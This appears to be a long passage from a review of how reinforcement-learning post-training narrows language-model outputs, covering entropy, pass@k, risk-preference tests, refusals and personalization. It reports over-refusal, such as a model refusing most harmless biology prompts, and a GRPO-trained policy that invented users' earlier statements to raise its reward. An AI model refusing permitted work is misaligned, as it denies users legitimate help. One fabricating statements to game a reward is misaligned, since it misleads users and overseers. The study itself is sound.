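A policy's entropy usually falls during RLVR. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cui and colleagues (2025) observed a sustained fall and related it to a covariance. In the softmax model, a small update lowers entropy by roughly the covariance between each option's log probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly favors options that were already likely. In the first bakery update, where the list and the recommendation earned 1 and the reframing earned 0, the covariance is 0.024, and entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.874.

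Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve, R = −a · e^H + b, that relates accuracy R to entropy H, with constants a and b. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. On this account, a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when none is left. The fit alone doesn't establish that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that had learned everything it could from its training problems would also have low entropy and stop improving.

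Removing errors also lowers entropy, so narrowing is easier to see when only correct answers are compared. In one comparison in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO reduced the embedding distance among a small Qwen2.5 model's correct answers by 27% to 50% on each of the six mathematics test sets. The correct answers became more alike even though no rater had expressed a preference among them.

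### The pass@k dispute

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions in pass@k at large k. They concluded that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

A model that solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers p to 0.1% on that problem but makes the model more reliable on easier ones, pass@1 can rise even though the chance of solving the hard problem in 256 attempts falls to 23%.

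*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 had risen by 2.1 percentage points and its pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper's conclusion, "RL sharpens. It does not expand," is too strong for this evidence. The fall in pass@64 could come from a single problem, since solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give those two scores.

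ProRL (2025), a project at Nvidia, challenged Yue and colleagues' conclusion by training a small model for longer and on a broader set of tasks. Training ran for more than 2,000 steps, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. RLVR therefore does not necessarily lower pass@k.

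Pass@k can also miss narrowing. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct answers. After adjustment for length, the GRPO model's correct answers were 15% less varied in wording. Yet neither method consistently scored higher at pass@8 or pass@32 on school mathematics. On harder problems, neither method significantly increased the number the model could solve, and rejection fine-tuning reduced it.

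### Overtraining

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most of the damage comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR commonly samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which makes the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability towards the correct solutions that the model already samples most.

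They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of training effort spent on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so the later epochs reduced variety with almost no gain in accuracy.

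Yuan and colleagues also argue that RLVR does teach models to solve new problems, but that losses on other problems hide these gains. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that had previously been solvable. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Updates on problems with higher success rates caused progressively larger declines.

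The restricted training is stronger evidence than the count of newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some apparent gains and losses could be chance. The arithmetic for a single success is also less reliable than the researchers suggest. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so training on that problem could still help.

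### Counting every solution to a puzzle

Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, which makes it hard to measure how many a model has lost. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can find every solution, so Zhou and Li could calculate coverage, the share of a puzzle's solutions that appeared at least once in 320 attempts.

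| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The PPO model's coverage rose early in training because the model learned to produce a valid format, which fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had. Coverage then fell by two thirds from the best checkpoint, though the final model's was still slightly higher than the base model's.

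At step 275, the model could still solve 64% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions it had found then. Coverage also halved on puzzles that it solved at every checkpoint, so forgetting how to solve the harder puzzles does not fully explain the loss.

Most of the change happened before the first arithmetic operation. Under PPO, the average drop in log probability per token was 16 times as large there as in the rest of the solution, and under GRPO it was 11 times as large. When Zhou and Li supplied a neglected opening, such as "4 ×", the final PPO model completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the opening.

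An SFT model learned the task and kept more than twice the coverage, so learning the task did not require narrowing. In the comparisons of assistants, by contrast, SFT often caused the largest loss. The Olmo 3 sequence also raised accuracy while keeping the first calculation varied, so the effect of RLVR depends on the training before it.

Using a different optimiser may also help. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's parameters and favour those that raise the reward, gave broader reasoning coverage than GRPO. If so, narrowing cannot be caused only by giving all correct answers the same reward.

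### The Echo Trap

Training can make agents that act over several turns so repetitive that they stop performing well. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on a gambling task (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and online shopping (WebShop). Early in the Bandit runs, the models reasoned in varied ways about the options and their likely rewards, but later they repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, in which training suppresses exploration and reinforces a template that once earned reward.

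The spread of rewards among attempts often shrank before performance fell. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, when the model was performing almost at its best, and average reward collapsed at step 90. The size of the gradient also spiked at step 90, and models rarely recovered after such spikes. In Sokoban, the spread gave little warning because it collapsed together with average reward near step 10. Entropy declined steadily in a run that learned well but often rose or became erratic in runs that collapsed, so falling entropy by itself was not a sign of trouble.

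In Frozen Lake, training only on the half of the prompts whose rewards varied most prevented the PPO collapse. This supports the idea that prompts with nearly uniform rewards contribute to the problem. WebShop did not collapse under either PPO or GRPO, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's existing language skills and high initial rewards. They used a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop and a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the other tasks, so model size could explain part of the difference.

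### A theory of sudden collapse

Huang and colleagues also found sudden drops in accuracy in single-turn reasoning. On AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Phi models improved and then collapsed. This happened with GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO plus a KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) penalty. The JS divergence compares each of two policies with their average.

Their theory treats each sampled solution as an attempt. Let U_i be the direction in parameter space that makes attempt i more likely. An update on attempt j, with advantage A_j and learning rate η, changes the log probability of attempt i by about

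η · A_j · K_ij, where K_ij = U_i · U_j

If K_ij is positive, reinforcing one attempt also reinforces the other. Roughly, two attempts belong to the same strategy if K_ij is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other attempts in the sample.

The first theorem covers runs whose accuracy stays between 0 and 1. After a short initial period, one strategy for a given question is very likely to hold almost all the probability, and to keep it until about 1/η updates into training, where η is the learning rate. The experiments used a learning rate of 10^−6, so this is about a million updates. In the proof, the change in a strategy's probability is its current probability times a fitness, which depends on the strategy's couplings with attempts at all the training problems. The couplings and advantages are treated as constant for a short window, and the next step of the proof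 is that the policy's average advantage tends to rise until one strategy dominates.

The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies, which is proportional to

m · N^(P − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that the model had for any question before RLVR, N is the number of test questions, and P is accuracy. The last term, γ, is the probability that a strategy for one question also produces the right answer to another. If that rarely happens, a correct answer identifies the question it belongs to, so an accurate model needs enough strategies to carry that information. Huang and colleagues conclude that RLVR reduces the number of strategies until there are too few to sustain accuracy, which then collapses.

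A third theorem shows that a fixed KL or JS penalty can fail to prevent concentration when one strategy earns enough extra reward. This extends the earlier arithmetic of score gaps to JS. If the bakery list starts with a probability of 0.60, the optimum is guaranteed to give it at least 0.99 once its reward exceeds every other strategy's by 4.2β under the standard KL penalty, 40β under the forward KL or 69β under JS. The theorem does not cover strategies with equal rewards.

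Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. Let v_i be the gradient of attempt i's log probability with respect to the model's output logits. For a group of G attempts at one question, the index is

|Σ v_i|² / Σ |v_i|²

The index equals G if all the gradients are identical and is close to 1 if they have little in common. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for models that have not yet had RLVR. For 16 gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early, long before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. It can therefore detect a slight alignment of gradients but is a poor guide to when accuracy will fall.

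### Gaps in the theory

The first theorem concerns the strategies for one question, while the second counts strategies across all the test questions, so the two do not conflict in the way Huang and colleagues claim. With 500 questions, 80% accuracy and γ close to zero, their estimate of the constants puts the second theorem's minimum at about 290 strategies. A model with exactly one strategy per question would have 500, so it could be fully collapsed in the sense of the first theorem and still satisfy the second.

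The proofs also make incompatible assumptions about how quickly the policy changes. The proof of the first theorem requires the policy to concentrate on one strategy within fewer updates than an answer has tokens, but the proof of the second assumes that no attempt's probability changes by more than a small fraction over those same updates.

The first proof also assumes that two strategies for a question almost never have exactly the same average advantage. But under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, two methods that always reach the right answer have the same advantage. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that one of two equally reliable methods must disappear, although the rich-get-richer effect or sampling noise could still eliminate one.

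Huang and colleagues found that all the models they tested, with 1.7 billion to 72 billion parameters, satisfied the lower bound. A model with one strategy per question could also satisfy it, so this result does not test whether losing strategies causes accuracy to collapse. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, provides better evidence because it balances several strategies during training and avoided the collapse.

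One of their examples suggests that a collapsed model can also choose a working method but fail to finish it. Asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence, the model found the right ratio, applied the right formula and reached 273375/703125, which equals 243/625. It then gave 9/25 as its final answer. The training gave wrong answers a reward of 0.1 if they had the required format, which may have encouraged the model to produce a formatted answer without completing the calculation.

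### From mathematics to conversation

These experiments show that a model can narrow without any human preference for familiar or cautious answers. The feedback loop from training on sampled answers does not depend on where the reward comes from, so it could also operate when a reward model scores advice. Advice may also lose variety mainly at the start, as the solutions did, given Yang and colleagues' finding about stock openings. An assistant that always opens with "Here are some things to consider" is then less likely to make a direct recommendation.

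The causes of narrowing are harder to separate in conversation than in mathematics. Two correct proofs earn the same reward, but a reward model will usually score a balanced list and a direct recommendation at least slightly differently. One strategy may then become dominant because of its score, its starting probability or both. For this reason, and because RLVR often omits the KL penalty, the speed and extent of narrowing in mathematics are poor guides to narrowing in a chat assistant.

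Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses no checker, is a closer parallel to RLHF. It rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, even when the majority is wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a simplified version with an added term that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. With ten possible answers, the policy almost always collapses onto the answer it initially favoured if the term's strength is below 0.10, and always spreads out if it is above about 0.28. Between those values, the result depends on the starting policy. A reward model with a typicality bias would create a milder version of this problem, because it would also favour answers that are already likely.

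Conversation may also lack the sudden failure that makes collapse visible in mathematics. Huang and colleagues' lower bound requires different questions to have different right answers. They note that it does not apply to GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because unrelated questions share the same answer letters. Similarly, one balanced list of advice about savings, family and risk could pass as a reasonable answer to thousands of questions about changing jobs. A model could settle on that list for all of them without lowering its average score.

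Losing alternatives can also matter more for advice than for proofs. A student who needs one correct proof loses little if the model always gives the same one, but someone deciding whether to open a bakery may need an answer that the model no longer gives. These experiments cannot show whether RLHF makes advice more cautious, because a checker that only marks answers right or wrong does not measure how cautious they are.

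## Tests for generic and cautious behaviour

Researchers test whether the remaining answers are cautious by offering models gambles, sending them harmless requests that look dangerous, and asking them questions they may be unable to answer. They test for generic behaviour by varying the user.

### What makes a choice risk-averse

Economists call people risk-averse if they would accept a sure amount smaller than a gamble's expected value instead of the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that seems just as good to them. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50, so someone who would swap it for a sure $40 is risk-averse.

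A risk-averse person still takes some gambles. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models towards a specific degree of risk aversion. An agent with that degree of risk aversion would value that coin flip at about $38 but would still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. Their written description of the target character includes the phrase "risk-averse, not timid". One of the trained models, Gemma-4-31B, ended up timid, and was over-cautious on every item of a test with gambles close to the target's point of indifference. A test has to include some clearly favourable gambles to distinguish a timid model from a risk-averse one.

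### Fine-tuning that made a model cautious

The largest shift towards caution comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, which the company OpenPipe had already optimised, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, with about 60 examples for each value. They trained one model on each set and a fourth on all three. The training used no reward model or policy gradient, so it does not test RLHF.

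The researchers asked each model 180 times whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. The model trained on all three sets chose "risk-averse" in 98% of responses. They also gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would stake on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The starting model staked an average of $6.98, and the model trained on all three sets staked an average of $1.82.

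That bet has no expected gain, so a risk-neutral player would not care how much to stake, and a risk-averse one would stake nothing. Asking the models to divide money between a US stock fund and government debt is more informative, because stocks usually return more. Given historical returns from outside recessions, the starting model put 54% into stocks and the combined model 35%, so the combined model had become more cautious. It also staked the least when the researchers told every model to be risk-loving.

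The model trained only to be harmless always called itself risk-neutral and staked exactly $5, whereas the starting model's stakes had varied widely. Its answers had narrowed to the middle option rather than the safest one. The model trained only to be helpful behaved almost identically. Only the combined model became strongly risk-averse. It had three times as many training examples, so the amount of training may matter as much as the mixture of values.

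Ouyang, Yun and Zheng also report that the mean "investment score" fell from 0.124 to 0.001, which they interpret as excessive caution. The models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. A large increase scored 1, a large cut scored −1, and both "no change" and "no information is provided" scored 0. A pessimistic forecaster would score below zero, so 0.001 more likely means that the combined model almost always predicted no change or declined to predict, which is evasive but not risk-averse.

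### Gambles and questionnaires

Comparisons of base models with ordinary assistants show much smaller changes. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a 13-question risk-tolerance test from financial planning. After instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 26.9 to 22.7. Lower scores mean less risk tolerance, but all four are in the "average" band.

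Instruction training also made the models easier to steer. When Wang, Li and Chen prompted the Llama base model, it scored 31 with an aggressive prompt and 21 with a cautious one. The instruction-trained version scored 42 and 15. A model that is cautious by default may therefore still be able to choose boldly when prompted, at least on a questionnaire.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found no risk aversion in two instruction-trained models. They fitted a formula in which winning x dollars has a value of x^α, so an α above 1 indicates risk-seeking. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, α was about 1.22, which makes a coin flip for $100 worth about $57 to the model if it takes the odds at face value. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, α was 1.005, which is practically risk-neutral, but the prompts stated each gamble's expected value, so OLMo may simply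 have compared two numbers. The study did not test base models, so it cannot show what training changed.

Newer models often treat simple gambles as arithmetic problems. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models an even chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it valued as much as the gamble, was 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6's was 9.5, which is the risk-neutral result on a test that offers sure amounts in whole tokens. Early models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for example by letting them reason before answering.

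Models regain some caution when the sums are larger. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and measured how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
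| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | near 0% | near 0% |

All six are trained assistants, so post-training does not always make a model more cautious as the stakes rise. People also tend to become more cautious with larger sums, and the models may have learned this from human text.

In thirteen more realistic scenarios, most models remained close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of those six, it had to invest teachers' pension savings and chose a certain return of about 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%. The reason it gave was that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. A human fund manager could reasonably give the same reason, so departing from risk neutrality is not necessarily a fault.

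### From gambles to advice

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), models' choices between lotteries did not predict how risky their advice was. Their answers to a survey designed for people, with questions about activities such as skydiving, did predict it. The advice came from 29 models responding to 508 real dilemmas collected from 254 people, including one from someone considering paying for training to start a new career. A separate language model compared the replies and judged which were riskier.

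The 29 models were slightly more risk-averse than the human participants, and their scores varied less. The models' scores may vary less partly because each is an average of repeated answers, which reduces noise. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, that both models they tested were more risk-averse than people.

The models did not always recommend the safe option, though. Fish and colleagues fitted an equation for how often a reply recommends the riskier of two courses of action. It gives a rate of about 57% when the model and the user both score 4 on the seven-point survey. People rated Grok 4.20's reply the riskier one about four times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra's. These comparisons cover finished assistants from several developers, so they cannot show whether RLHF caused the differences between models.

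### Refusals

Over-refusal tests use prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. XSTest, from 2023, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. It also includes unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench has a much larger set of prompts, which language models helped to write.

Current models do well on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts pooled from over-refusal tests. It describes the classic sets as close to saturated, so they now show little difference between models.

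Some models still refuse many prompts on specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused fewer than 1% of all prompts, including the more sensitive ones, so their low rates do not show that they could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. One change of framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%. The harmless category has only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so the exact percentages could change considerably with different prompts.

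Developers can also reduce refusals by changing the reward. Older safety training taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse, which works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward based on the answer rather than the user's presumed intent. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. A model can then earn some reward by explaining why lithium batteries catch fire but not how to ignite one.

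OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer on such questions and much more helpful than models trained to refuse, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model less likely to refuse if the reward favours that. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. But a test that counts only refusals would miss the caution that remains in partial answers.

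### Hedging and overconfidence

Hedging is harder to score because it is sometimes the right response. A different benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2025), starts with 100 questions that every leading model tested could answer from a supplied passage. It then alters them so that declining to answer becomes correct, and counts false refusals separately from missed refusals. A model that declined every question would have no missed refusals but many false ones.

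There is some evidence that trained assistants are evasive. OpenAI noticed long hedging answers from InstructGPT, and many of the 30 models that Ouyang, Yun and Zheng first surveyed declined to say what kind of investor they were. Models that declined more often also staked less in the $10 bet, by about 1.2 cents for each refusal out of 180, after adjustment for whether the model called itself risk-loving. A model that always declined would therefore stake about $2.20 less than one that never did. This correlation across models from many developers does not show which stage of training made them evasive.

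On factual questions, post-training can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the two matched closely, so answers the model rated 70% likely to be correct were right about 70% of the time. After post-training, they matched much less closely. Raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, which would push in the same direction, although Lamparth and colleagues found no change in confidence under an ordinary reward.

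These findings can be compatible, because a model can be overconfident in an answer and still add a disclaimer. For example, it could assign a 95% probability to an answer that should get 70%, then recommend consulting a professional. The recommendation makes the answer sound careful but doesn't correct the probability. RLHF might also make a model too certain about facts and too guarded about personal decisions. To test this, researchers would have to measure both tendencies in the same model before and after RLHF.

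### The same questions for every user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of generic behaviour after policy-gradient training. Bose, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ask a user, played by a language model, five questions about how an answer should be presented. Another model then wrote the answer, and the reward depended on how well that answer suited the user.

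On one medical problem, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the eight cared about any of these. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, and the model carried on regardless.

Bose and colleagues measured adaptivity, which is how often the next question differed when two users had answered the previous one differently. They also scored the final answers on a scale where 0% means no better than an answer written without knowledge of the user, and 100% means as good as one written with complete knowledge of the user.

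| Problems | Adaptivity before GRPO | Adaptivity after GRPO | Answer score before GRPO | Answer score after GRPO | Score when assuming average preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17% | 21% | 22% | 71% | 73% |
| Competition mathematics | 29% | 0% | 29% | 76% | 74% |
| Social reasoning | 29% | 28% | 31% | 71% | 82% |
| Common sense | 22% | 22% | 18% | 55% | 72% |

Mathematics was the only subject in which GRPO made the questions much less adaptive. In the other subjects, the model already ignored most differences between users before training, and GRPO did not correct this. The answers suited users much better after training, but in three of the four subjects, asking no questions and assuming average preferences worked better still.

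Bose and colleagues blame the reward, which is given only at the end of the conversation and does not show which questions were useful. The policy therefore settles on a sequence of questions that works adequately on average. The very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) may also have contributed. A much smaller statistical model that learned which preferences tend to occur together changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time and produced better answers on all four sets.

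The trained policy was not cautious, since asking about storytelling is no safer than asking about technical detail. When the simulated users were more talkative, one version of the policy made up earlier statements by those users because this raised its reward.

Some models can classify people differently but make similar choices when playing them. Liu, Yang and Tam wrote descriptions of 400 imaginary people and asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to classify their attitudes to risk. It labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse, but when it played the same people in a series of gambles, the average α was 1.22 for both sexes. Its choices were generic in that changing the person made almost no difference. Choices that matched the classifications would not necessarily have been better, because the classifications rely heavily on stereotypes.

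### Positive stories and training for the worst case

In fiction, the safe choice may be a pleasant plot. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared stories by people and language models in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* and found that the models' stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension. Comparing models with human authors cannot show whether RLHF caused this, because the example answers used in SFT could also teach a model to write happy endings.

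A reward for positive text can have this effect. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in as positive a tone as possible, and compared ordinary RLHF with a risk-averse version. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, so a very good answer can make up for a very bad one. The risk-averse version maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over only the worst outcomes. Its training starts with all the sampled responses, so that the model can learn from successes, and then gradually drops the highest-scoring ones until only a chosen share of the lowest-scoring ones is left.

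The two objectives can rank answers differently. Suppose a direct recommendation to open the bakery scores 1 on 60% of occasions and 0 on the rest, while the balanced list always scores 0.5. The recommendation has the higher average, 0.6, but it averages 0.2 over the worst half of occasions, so CVaR ranks the list higher.

On the reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original GPT-2, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. One opening called the film awful and the plot stupid, and broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model's continuation described the acting as fantastic. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.966 under both methods, so aiming for the worst case did not make the wording more repetitive than ordinary RLHF did. Chaudhary and colleagues did not measure whether the reviews made the same points.

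### Where "risk-averse" is the right word

The term "risk-averse" fits CVaR training and a model that consistently accepts less money on average in exchange for certainty, as Claude Sonnet 5 did at high stakes. But the objective of ordinary RLHF is risk-neutral about reward, even when the highest-scoring advice is to keep a safe job.

Refusals are a poor measure of risk aversion. When a model declines to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, researchers can't infer its certainty equivalent, and the model may be following a rule about which decisions to leave to people. Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude Opus 5.5's very frequent refusals as more extreme risk aversion.

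The balanced list in the bakery example is also hard to classify, because it recommends neither opening the bakery nor keeping the job. It would be cautious in its effects if people who received it kept their jobs more often than people who received a direct answer. Researchers could find this out only by tracking what users did afterwards.

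## Observations of released models and their users

Anyone can test a released model for narrowing by asking it the same question many times. These tests show what users get but rarely why, because most developers publish little about how they trained a model. The first widely read report of narrowing was wrong about the cause.

### The 2022 reports and their correction

Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a later model trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept giving the evasive reply that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. Even after Janus rewrote part of the reply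 to say something different, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

Janus also relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-optimized a model for a positive-sentiment reward. The model's continuations of every fiction prompt the team tried led to a wedding party. The plot usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The anecdote is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF because it is second-hand and the reward was for positive sentiment, but it fits the predicted effect of a weak KL penalty.

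Janus originally blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, including in the post's title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. By then, Janus had discussed the model's supposed RLHF training with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply from the company where Janus had done the work.

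The reply also included tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not strongly favor 97, and the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of text-davinci-003 across four random-number prompts. Another of Janus's examples was a story that kept ending with its narrator, a lawyer hired by a chatbot, walking out. In the reply's test, the base model, davinci, wrote the same ending in six of ten attempts. But those attempts used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output, so they are weak evidence that the base model was equally repetitive.

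The writer Gwern Branwen objected in a comment that next-token entropy was the wrong measure because it mostly reflects wording. In Branwen's experience, text-davinci-003 kept writing rhymed, greeting-card verse even when told not to rhyme, while text-davinci-002 varied its poems easily. The reply's author agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure and had tried embeddings, but found they placed similar answers far apart.

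The dispute showed that a model can narrow after imitating highly rated samples, without a policy gradient, and that outsiders could not tell from the outputs which method OpenAI had used. It did not rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowing.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Open models avoid the problem of undisclosed training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The post-trained models favoured 7, and Meta's version, Llama-Instruct, chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

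The models also played games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and counter its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, a similar program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

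| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Because every version started from the same base model, the differences must come from post-training or from the prompt format, which West and Potts fitted to each model. But none of the post-training recipes applied a policy gradient to human preferences. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Meta combined SFT and DPO with rejection sampling, which selects the best of several answers. The games also test randomness, and a model that is bad at choosing a hiding place could still give varied advice.

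The poetry test is closer to ordinary use. West and Potts ran four contests, each on a different topic, with five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3 model. In 720 paired comparisons, people chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred overall. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, one for preference and none for pleasantness. Across the poems, preference had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality. Four contests are a small sample, though, and the winning poems show the models' best work rather than their typical work.

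### Different answers to the same question

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 assistants on 1,100 prompts, most of them from real ChatGPT conversations, that allow many good answers. They drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so their measure is close to a count of response strategies. A classifier trained on human labels made these judgments and agreed with people on 79% of test pairs.

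GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Smaller models usually gave more, with 6.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 5.7 for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these varied answers were poor. On a score out of 10 that also counts quality, Llama 3.2 1B got 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. But Gemma 2 2B got the highest score of all, 4.6, so its variety did not come only from bad answers.

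Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves as a human baseline, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues print. All eight people worked or studied at the same university, so the baseline probably understates human variety.

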